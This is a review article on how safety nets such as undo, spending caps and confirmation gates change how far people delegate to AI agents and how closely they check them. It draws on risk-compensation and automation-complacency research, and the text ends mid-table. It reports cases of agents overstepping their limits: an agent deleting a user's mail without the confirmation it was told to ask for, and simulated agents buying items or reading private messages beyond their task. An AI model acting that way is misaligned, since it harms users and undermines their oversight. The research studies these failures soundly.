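# Laboratory experiments on how safety nets change delegation to automated agents

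## The question, the terms and a simple model

Experiments on safety nets and delegation examine which tasks people hand to automated agents, and how closely they check the work, when something limits the damage from an agent's mistakes. The agents are recent, but economists, road-safety researchers and psychologists of cockpit automation have argued for decades about whether protected people take less care. Researchers studying agents take their hypotheses and much of their method from this earlier work.

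Suppose a person with several thousand unread emails is considering letting an agent clear the inbox. The agent would archive newsletters, delete junk and answer simple requests. Some mail programs delete messages permanently, while others have an undo button that restores anything the agent removed in the past thirty days. Without the button, the person might decline, or might accept but read the list of proposed deletions first. With it, the person might hand over the whole inbox and never open the list. The person can then recover some messages with the button, but will also lose others that a careful reading of the list would have saved. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

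This is now an everyday choice. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Egbon (2026) told readers of the technology site Engadget that giving Anthropic's AI model Claude access to their email can be useful, but warned against letting it send messages without their approval.

### Terms

An agent is software that takes actions for a person, such as sending, buying, deleting or editing. Software that only gives advice, such as recommending emails for deletion, is an adviser. Delegation means handing a task to an agent. An agent's reliability is the proportion of cases it handles correctly.

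A safety net is any feature that prevents or limits the loss from an agent's mistake. Undo is the ability to reverse an action the agent has already carried out. A cap is a limit, set in advance, on what the agent can spend, change or lose, such as fifty deletions a day or $20 per purchase. A confirmation gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow or deny an action.

Some features that look like undo do not restore the earlier state. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, point out that a pending charge or a database entry can be rolled back cleanly, but no protocol can take back an email that the wrong person has already read. An undo button for deleted mail is therefore a much stronger safety net than one for sent mail, even if the two buttons look identical.

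Researchers can observe three kinds of response to a safety net. Task choice is which tasks a person delegates and how risky they are. Vigilance is how much the person checks, measured by time spent, inspections or tests run. Error detection is the share of the agent's mistakes that the person finds. Researchers have to consider it together with false alarms, because someone who rejects every proposed deletion will catch all the wrong ones. Error detection also does not always increase with vigilance. A user may spend ten minutes checking the list and still miss the one contract among the newsletters.

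To score detection, experimenters need to know where the mistakes are, so they usually plant them. A planted mistake is called a seeded error. It may be a failure at the task or an overreach action, which goes beyond what the task asked for. For example, an agent told to archive newsletters might also cancel the subscriptions.

### Three traditions with one question

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels or is better protected. The classic source is Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a study of the American rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Engineers had forecast how many lives the rules would save by assuming that people would drive as before. Peltzman, an economist, assumed that drivers trade some safety for speed and thrills, so a device that makes crashes less harmful also gives them a reason to drive faster. The idea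 is slightly older. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, credit it to Lave and Weber in 1970 and state it as a prediction that consumers respond to safer products "by becoming less vigilant about safety".

Ex ante moral hazard is taking less care to prevent a loss because someone or something else will bear it. According to Parra and Winter's *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (2023), the phrase "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade, where it spread in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the economist Kenneth Arrow brought it into economic theory in 1963. They explain that an insured person bears the full burden of being careful but receives only part of the benefit. A policy can require fire extinguishers, but it cannot specify how closely a driver watches the road. Ex post moral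 hazard, by contrast, is spending more after the loss has happened, for instance on medical care that an insurer pays for.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by a person who has come to rely on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a computer flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently at any level of reliability.

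These literatures overlap, but they explain reduced care differently. A complacent operator has stopped expecting errors, whereas an insured driver may expect as many crashes as before but mind them less. If an undo button also makes an agent seem more dependable, participants could check less for either reason, so an experiment on undo has to hold the agent's reliability fixed and tell participants what it is.

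Bhatia and Neuman apply moral hazard and risk compensation directly to agents. Their main worry is that if mistakes are very easy to reverse, developers who want fewer interruptions for users may let agents guess more often. They present this as a hypothesis and say the effect has not been measured. There is also reason to expect a small effect in some settings. Grignon, Hurley and colleagues explain in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that health economists have paid little attention to ex ante moral hazard because no policy covers the pain of an illness or the risk of dying from it. Similarly, if an agent deletes an invitation and the user misses the event, an undo button can restore only the invitation.

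### The payoff from delegating

A small model shows how a net can change behaviour even when nobody is careless or confused. The user's expected payoff from delegating a task is

B − p(1 − d)(1 − r)L − c

where B is the benefit of having the task done, p the probability that the agent makes an error, d the chance that checking catches it, r the share of the loss that the net recovers, L the loss and c the cost of checking. Without a check, d and c are both zero. Refusing to delegate pays nothing. The middle term is the expected harm.

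Undo and a cap both enter the model through r. Capping a $100 loss at $20, for example, works like r = 0.8. A confirmation gate acts mainly on d and c, because it shows the user the action before it happens, and its value depends on whether the user looks.

Suppose the routine inbox task has a benefit of $6, an error probability of 0.1 and a possible loss of $100. A check costs $2 and catches 70% of errors. A riskier task, such as letting the agent answer clients, has a benefit of $10 and an error probability of 0.3, with the same possible loss and check.

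| Task and net | Payoff without checking | Payoff with checking | Best choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, no net | −$4.00 | $1.00 | Delegate and check | $3.00 |
| Routine, r = 0.8 | $4.00 | $3.40 | Delegate, no check | $2.00 |
| Riskier, no net | −$20.00 | −$1.00 | Refuse | $0 |
| Riskier, r = 0.8 | $4.00 | $6.20 | Delegate and check | $1.80 |

In the routine task without a net, unchecked errors would cost $10 on average, more than the task is worth. A $2 check reduces that loss to $3 and leaves the user $1 ahead. With a net that recovers 80% of any loss, the average loss is $2 without a check and $0.60 with one. The check would then save $1.40 but still cost $2, so a sensible user skips it.

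Checking is worthwhile when pd(1 − r)L is greater than c. For the routine task, the user stops checking altogether once r rises above about 0.71. Below that point, a better net does not change the user's behaviour, so harm falls as an engineer would forecast. Real people will not all switch at the same point, but the model gives a reason why an experiment with a weak net could find no response and one with a stronger net could find a large response.

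### The offset

The offset is the share of a safety net's expected reduction in harm that is lost because users change their behaviour. If the user had kept checking, the net would have lowered the harm in the routine task from $3 to $0.60, a reduction of $2.40. The actual reduction is $1, so $1.40 of the expected reduction is lost, an offset of 58%.

Traffic researchers have an equivalent formula. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same. The offset is −f, so f is −0.58 in the inbox example. At f = 0 people do not respond, and at f = −1 their response cancels the entire gain. Below −1 the measure does net harm. A positive f means people become more careful, which Evans thinks possible for seat belts, because fastening one may remind the driver that crashes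 happen. Evans also objects to the name "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the description of what people did.

Researchers can sometimes measure an offset directly, as in one experiment from that chapter. Evans and Herman set a stationary car's acceleration to high or low and asked drivers in it to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The higher acceleration gave drivers 0.50 seconds of extra margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it. The experiment measured seconds of margin on a private road, not crashes, but the drivers had clearly taken the car's ability into account.

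Estimates for safety devices in real traffic vary widely. Peltzman's 1975 article, quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, noted that engineering studies implied 20% more road deaths without the mandatory devices, and concluded that offsets had cancelled virtually all of this gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering effect of the devices was much larger. Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2 for compulsory seat-belt laws and regards a value near −1 as ruled out. In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics accept an offsetting response in principle but argue about its magnitude.

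Theory cannot settle how large the effect is. LibreTexts gives the example of a driver whose car becomes twice as safe and who then drives so much harder that the accident risk is unchanged. With other preferences, the risk would fall. The inbox model is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If a check costs $2.50 instead of $2 and the net recovers 65% of a loss, a user who knows these figures stops checking, and the expected harm rises from $3 to $3.50. The user is still better off, because the payoff rises from $0.50 to $2.50. A safety net can therefore increase harm even when nobody makes a mistake.

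### Real and believed protection

People can respond only to protection they know or suspect they have. James Hedlund made this the first rule in *Risky Business* (2000), a lecture for injury-prevention workers reviewing the debate on risk compensation. Gamble and Walker (2016) quote his rule as "If I don't know it's there, I won't compensate" in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, then report a helmet experiment that puts the rule in doubt. Evans gives the example of the protective beams inside car doors. Most drivers don't know the beams are there, so f must be very close to zero.

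The model therefore needs two values of r. The value the user believes determines whether they delegate and whether they check, while the actual value determines how much money is lost. If the user of the routine task does not know about a net with r = 0.8, they keep checking and the harm falls to $0.60. However, a user who does not know about the net will also keep refusing the riskier task and forgo the $6.20 it would now bring.

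The opposite error is worse. If the user believes that the net recovers 80% of a loss but it recovers only 30%, the user stops checking and the expected harm is $7, more than twice the $3 with no net. A user with correct beliefs would have kept checking, and the expected harm would have been $2.10.

Evans describes what may be the same effect among pedestrians. In a five-year comparison by Herms, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. The comparison was observational, and Evans inferred the pedestrians' beliefs from the accident counts.

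Undo is especially prone to this kind of error. A person can reverse only the mistakes they know about, and someone who has stopped checking the agent's work will find fewer before the thirty days run out. The user's trust in the advertised r therefore lowers the real r.

A case from February 2026 shows how wide the gap can become. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent started deleting mail without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation, which is that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the software condenses a long history to make room for more. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in the post that Willison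 (2026) reproduces; she had to run to the computer. Yue mistook an instruction for a confirmation gate, which would have blocked the deletions until she approved them, whether or not the agent still had the instruction. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox could not reveal the difference.

An experiment on safety nets should therefore ask participants how much protection they think they have. It should also vary what they are told separately from what the net does, for example in a factorial design. Telling participants about the net can create a demand effect, in which they change their behaviour to match what they think the researcher wants. For example, participants who see a prominent undo button may guess that the researcher hopes to see reckless behaviour, and act recklessly as a result.

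### Why harm is only half the measure

With the net in place, the user in the example delegates both tasks. Expected harm across the two rises from $3 to $3.80, but the user's total payoff rises from $1 to $10.20, mostly because a useful task that was too dangerous before is now worth delegating. More delegation can be the purpose of a safety net. Researchers who record errors and losses but not the value of the completed work cannot distinguish this outcome from carelessness.

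The gain is real only if the safety net eliminates the loss, as a working undo button does. Suppose an insurer pays the 80% instead. The user faces the same payoffs and makes the same choices, but the whole loss still occurs, averaging $10 on the unchecked routine task and $9 on the riskier one. After losses and checking costs, the combined net benefit to the user and the insurer is −$5, compared with $1 before the insurance. If a laboratory study pays participants according to their own earnings and covers the rest of the loss from the research budget, the researcher takes the insurer's place. The results will look like a gain from undo unless the researcher counts that money too.

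## Confirmation gates and standing permission rules

A confirmation gate reduces harm only if the user denies the wrong actions and allows the right ones. Each prompt also takes time, so designers try to show fewer. An AI model can screen the agent's actions and pass only the doubtful ones to the user, or the user can write standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both arrangements with a gate at every action and found that people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection.

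### One simulated day, three kinds of gate

The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. The day involved no real accounts or money, and participants received $10 whatever they decided.

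The approval group allowed or denied each action. For the review group, an AI model had sorted the actions before the study began, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. If they chose "ask", they were prompted about every action in that category. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

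| | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions approved when a prompt showed them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups. Participants saw seven fewer prompts each with rules than when approving everything, but writing the rules took time, and the study found no reliable saving overall.

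Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule; participants approved the other 133 at a prompt.

Participants in all three groups still reported high control, and their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably. A questionnaire would therefore have missed the difference in protection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, separately measures how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed a planted defect.

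### Did writing rules make people laxer?

The approval rates suggest a form of risk compensation. Someone who has just written four rules may feel protected and approve the remaining prompts with little scrutiny. The rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven overreach actions. Its approval rate for reading private messages was 74%, compared with 35% in the approval group.

The comparison is not fair, though, because the rules group saw only the actions that their own rules marked "ask". People who objected strongly to an agent reading their messages could write "never" and drop out of the count, so those who answered the prompt were more permissive.

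The published counts show how much this selection could matter. The 35 people in the rules group faced 245 overreach actions, and their rules settled 46 of these without a prompt. Even if they would have denied all 46 when asked, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, against 40% in the approval group. Selection of prompts can therefore explain only part of the gap, but the remaining 14 points are only slightly more than the margin of error on the main comparison.

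The groups may also have contained different kinds of people. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. The result was similar in the initial sample, where the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approval group, but the rules group had only 16 people, while the others had 34 and 44. Equal random assignment would normally put about 31 in each. If people told to write rules gave up more often before finishing, those who stayed may have been unusually easy-going. However, Yan had asked everyone beforehand what an assistant should be allowed to do, and adjusting for those answers barely changed the difference in approvals between the rules and review groups.

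The designs also differed in more than who wrote the rules. The rules group had an extra set-up screen and thought about categories of action just before the day began. The review group had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was a mild warning, while in the rules group it meant only that the user had asked to see that kind of action. Because of these differences, Yan compares the designs as whole packages and draws no causal conclusion about the approvals. It is fair to conclude that this set of rules protected people less than a gate at every action. Writing the rules may have made people careless, but several other explanations also fit the data.

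Yan labelled actions as overreach whether or not the participant minded them, so some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the approval group, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which many people would find helpful. In the rules group, 56 prompts showed participants actions that they had said before the task an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have stopped paying attention, or decided that $12 of insurance was reasonable after all.

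### Choosing "ask" and deciding in advance

A standing rule protects a user from a hasty decision only if it settles the decision in advance. Most of the rules in Yan's study did not, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still faced a confirmation gate at every action the rules covered.

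Choosing "ask" over a firm rule was often sensible. Three of the categories included both required actions and overreach, so a firm rule would have either allowed overreach or blocked required actions. "Never" rules did block 11 required actions. Before the task, participants had judged two examples from each category, and in 66 of the 140 cases their two answers differed. Most of those cases became "ask" rules. But in 22 cases a participant had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, and only 11 of these became the matching rule.

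The "ask" rule often failed to stop overreach involving private information. Of 35 participants, 23 chose it, and when prompted, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their messages. Both private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without losing anything useful, but participants could not know this when they wrote the rule.

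In the model of the previous section, an "ask" rule keeps the chance of catching an error, but the user has to make the effort of checking at each prompt. Yan concludes that "ask" in practice postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so this middle option is less cautious than it looks. One proposed remedy is for the software to detect repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

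That remedy assumes that repeated approvals show what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not be treated as a stable preference. A system that learned from tired users would permanently allow actions they had approved without paying attention.

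Some coding agents already invite people to set standing rules while answering a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. The user approved the command and accepted an offer not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which can rewrite the text of any file it is given. The user had therefore made a decision in advance about far more than the edit on the screen.

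A real system would also apply the rules less accurately than Yan's simulation, in which every action had a fixed, checked category. Yan separately tested an AI classifier that sorts an agent's tools into such categories. Under a simulated "never" rule, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should not have. A user who expects a "never" rule to block every tool it covers would therefore overestimate the protection.

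### Fewer prompts

Designers often assume that people will look harder at each prompt if there are fewer of them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports fell into both groups). They propose a file system that asks only about sensitive access, so that users make fewer and better-informed decisions. The reports show how approval fails, but people seldom report prompts that worked, so the counts don't measure how often gates prevent harm.

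Yan's review group provides a partial test of the assumption. Its members saw 10 prompts, seven of which showed overreach, while the approval group saw 18, also with seven showing overreach. Fewer interruptions and a higher share of bad actions should have made it easier for the review group to be suspicious, but its members approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, slightly more than the approval group's 40.3%.

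The review group may have taken longer over each prompt. Dividing total time by the number of prompts gives about 12 seconds per prompt in that group and 8 in the approval group. But the model had already removed most of the easy cases, such as adding a trip to the calendar, so the review group's average prompt was harder. The extra time did not lead to more blocking. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may also be too few to cause fatigue, in which case cutting them to ten would have little effect. The result is evidence against an immediate benefit from fewer prompts, but not against a benefit over weeks of use.

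### What the prompt shows

The content of a prompt seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless alone but break an earlier instruction in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file. The user then sees a prompt to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem.

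Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, six about safe requests and six about unsafe ones, using one of four confirmation designs. The first design gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the request, and the third also added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked them in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

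| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Linking the facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the further effect may be zero. Hossain and colleagues do not say how they assigned people to designs, and they call their analyses exploratory. Still, a fall from 55% to 24% is large compared with any effect of changing the number of prompts in Yan's study.

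The better prompts also made people refuse more safe requests. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than would be expected in ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people responded at the same rates, replacing the short description with the linked statement would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more safe ones. A typical decision would also take 17 seconds longer. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

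General caution can look like good detection in other studies too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They improved by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Some also missed what the agent was doing because the screen changed too quickly.

### When the gate comes

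A gate can come before the work starts, during it or at the end. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on which of four groups they were in, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action as it came up, do both, or do neither.

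Every participant worked through six tasks. Pilot participants had rated three of them (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) as riskier than the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). The riskier tasks came with flawed plans and the safer ones with correct plans, so the study cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

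He and colleagues expected that involvement would teach people when to trust the assistant. They scored trust in a plan as calibrated when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four groups. Three of the six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score exactly 0.5. Scores for individual tasks were 0.75 or above for the safer tasks and never above 0.27 for the riskier ones. Participants mostly believed the plans, and being able to edit them did not change that. One wrote that they left most of the default plans alone because "they looked fine". Trust in the execution was somewhat better calibrated, at about 0.65, but involvement did not improve it either.

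The effect on performance depended on whether there was a mistake that people could see and fix. The plan for the currency task combined two transactions in one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded with editing. In the Japan task, the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Checking each action raised the success rate from about 5% to between 22% and 23%, but more than three quarters of the people who had a gate still got a wrong result.

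Letting people edit the plan made results worse when the plan was already right. In the alarm task, it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 79%. Across all six tasks, success ranged from 47% to 56%, with no consistent advantage for any group. Involvement also increased people's mental effort and lowered their confidence.

The simple model in the previous section leaves out this damage because its checks can only catch errors. If e is the chance that a check spoils correct work, a check reduces total errors only when pd is greater than (1 − p)e. For the routine inbox task, where the agent errs 10% of the time and a check catches 70% of errors, checking adds more errors than it removes once it spoils more than about 8% of correct work. This threshold falls as agents become more reliable. A gate that offers only "allow" and "deny" cannot corrupt a plan, but it can still stop a useful action.

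Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared confirmation gates during a task with a single check at the end. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end must search the whole history for the first mistake, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Frequent checks avoid this but take time even when nothing is wrong, so their algorithm places checks to minimize the expected total time.

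Forty-eight people used a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, both with and without checks during the task. The checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having them. Tasks took about 29% less time when the mistake came early and 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had fewer steps to review.

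These results measure time and do not show how often users miss errors. The algorithm assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognize it as wrong. But in a preliminary study with eight people, reported in *When Should Users Check?*, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later. In the main experiment, six of every seven trials contained an error, which gives people a good reason to stay alert that they would not have with an agent that made one mistake a month.

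### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that is repeated. People habituated to prompts pay less attention to the fiftieth than to the first, even if the fiftieth matters more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the related term "approval fatigue" for when users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop looking closely at them.

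The idea of habituation has a longer history in computer security. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reviews experiments with browser and website warnings. In one, 53% of participants clicked through warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. Habituation may explain this, but people may also dismiss warnings because they misunderstand them, an explanation that *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) finds in the same literature. Brain imaging gives more direct evidence of habituation. When researchers showed people the same warnings repeatedly, activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell significantly.

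That review reports that attention recovers after a period without warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance slows the decline in attention. These findings help distinguish habituation from reasoned trust, because someone who had concluded from experience that the warnings were usually false would have no reason to change their mind when the box changed colour. The review also describes people remembering earlier warnings and applying them to other websites. If the same happens with agents, a program that asks about trivial things could make other programs' confirmation gates less effective.

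Laboratory sessions are usually too short to show how this develops over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in the records of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A person usually reviews a proposed change before a project accepts it, and this review acts as a confirmation gate. The study followed 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, through 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

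The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and the typical size of the code changes stayed about the same. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

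Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits these facts. They give particular weight to the comments because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

The weakest step is inferring from fewer comments that reviewers paid less attention. If the agents' code improved, someone who read every line as carefully as before would approve more of it and write fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. Changes were also not randomly assigned to reviewers. Experienced reviewers may have taken on different work, and people who had bad experiences with agents may have stopped reviewing their code. The median response time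 rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a change spent waiting, so it reveals little about attention.

An observational study cannot separate these explanations, however many reviews it includes. An experimenter could plant equally difficult defects early and late in a long series of reviews. If reviewers found fewer of the late defects, their scrutiny had declined, regardless of any change in the rest of the code. Changing the look of the review page for a random half of the reviewers would then help show whether habit was the cause.

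## Undo and the willingness to commit

Unlike a confirmation gate, undo lets users judge an action after seeing its result, so it should make them more willing to act when they are unsure. Economists call the value of being able to change course later "option value."

Suppose an agent offers to reorganize a user's files. The new arrangement has a 60% chance of suiting the user, which is worth $20, and a 40% chance of not suiting them, which wastes $40 worth of their time. With undo, the user can go back to the old arrangement for $5.

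- Without undo: 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $40 = −$4
- With undo: 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $5 = $10

A sensible user accepts the offer only when undo is available. But undo works only on problems the user notices, so a user who never notices any still loses $4 on average by accepting.

Undo can also change when checking is worthwhile. Suppose the user can pay $3 to try the arrangement on a copy and find out for certain whether it suits them. The trial raises the expected payoff from zero to $9 without undo but lowers it from $10 to $9 with undo, so a user who has undo does better to go ahead and inspect the result. An experiment that measured checking only before the action would record a loss of vigilance, even if the user checked just as carefully afterwards.

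### Choices people can take back

People like to be able to change their minds, but they don't foresee that this can make them less happy with their choices. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students choose which of their own prints to keep, and allowed only some of them to swap the print later. Those who could swap liked their prints less, although students asked to predict the effect expected no difference. In a further study, most people still wanted the chance to change. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people who are stuck with a choice find reasons to like it, and that being able to change it interferes with this.

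If the same happens with agents, undo could make people more willing to delegate but less pleased with the result. Someone who is still deciding whether to keep an agent's work may also continue looking for faults in it, which would counteract risk compensation. But the students were judging photographs they already knew well, so the study can only suggest this.

People will also give up money to keep options that are worth little to them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely gave participants a limited number of mouse clicks to spend in three virtual rooms. Each click inside a room earned a small random sum, and switching rooms used up a click. When doors shrank and vanished if ignored, participants switched rooms more often to keep them open, and earned less. They did so even in a version where they could bring a vanished door back. People may therefore want undo for more than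 its option value, and offering it may not fully remove their reluctance to give up an option.

Shops' return policies are the closest everyday parallel to undo, and research on them separates their effect on purchases from their effect on returns. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers buy a product under a strict policy and four return it, while 60 buy it under a lenient policy and nine return it. Returns more than double, but the share of purchases returned rises only from 10% to 15%, and shoppers keep 51 products instead of 36. Similarly, people may use an undo button often only because they are delegating more.

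*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. Lenient policies increased purchases more than returns, though the effect depended on the kind of leniency. Fuller refunds and less paperwork increased purchases. Accepting a wider range of items, such as sale goods, increased returns, while a longer deadline reduced them. Buyers with more time may grow attached to the product or keep putting off the return. Giving people longer to undo an agent's actions could likewise lead them to reverse fewer of its mistakes.

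### Adjusting an algorithm's forecast

Unlike undo, an override lets a person change or reject a choice before it takes effect, as a confirmation gate does. Believing that an override or undo will work may be enough to make someone delegate. The best-known experiments on control over algorithms concern overrides, so they provide only indirect evidence about undo.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know that it makes mistakes. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the test rankings of 20 real high-school students from nine facts about each, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, most of them chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged,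 compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. That share was 71% when they could move forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit moved a forecast by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

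Option value cannot easily explain this, because a shift of two percentiles does little to correct a typical error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but do not need much. If so, an undo button could increase delegation even when it recovers almost nothing.

These older experiments used a model that produced forecasts but took no actions, and participants knew it only from a short description. Later studies have mostly confirmed that people use a model more when they can adjust its output, but they have made the other findings less clear-cut.

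Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the comparison with 157 students forecasting share prices. Students used the algorithm more when they could change its forecasts by up to €5. A third group could instead choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% of that group used it. The researchers conclude that control over the inputs helps less than control over the results.

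*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the adjustment effect in a preregistered experiment with 280 people predicting bicycle rentals. Showing participants how the model worked had no significant effect on whether they chose it.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used another person as the alternative to the algorithm. Their 292 participants chose between estimates from the two, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the estimate they received, while others could adjust it freely.

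| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose it without adjustment | Chose it with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Own forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
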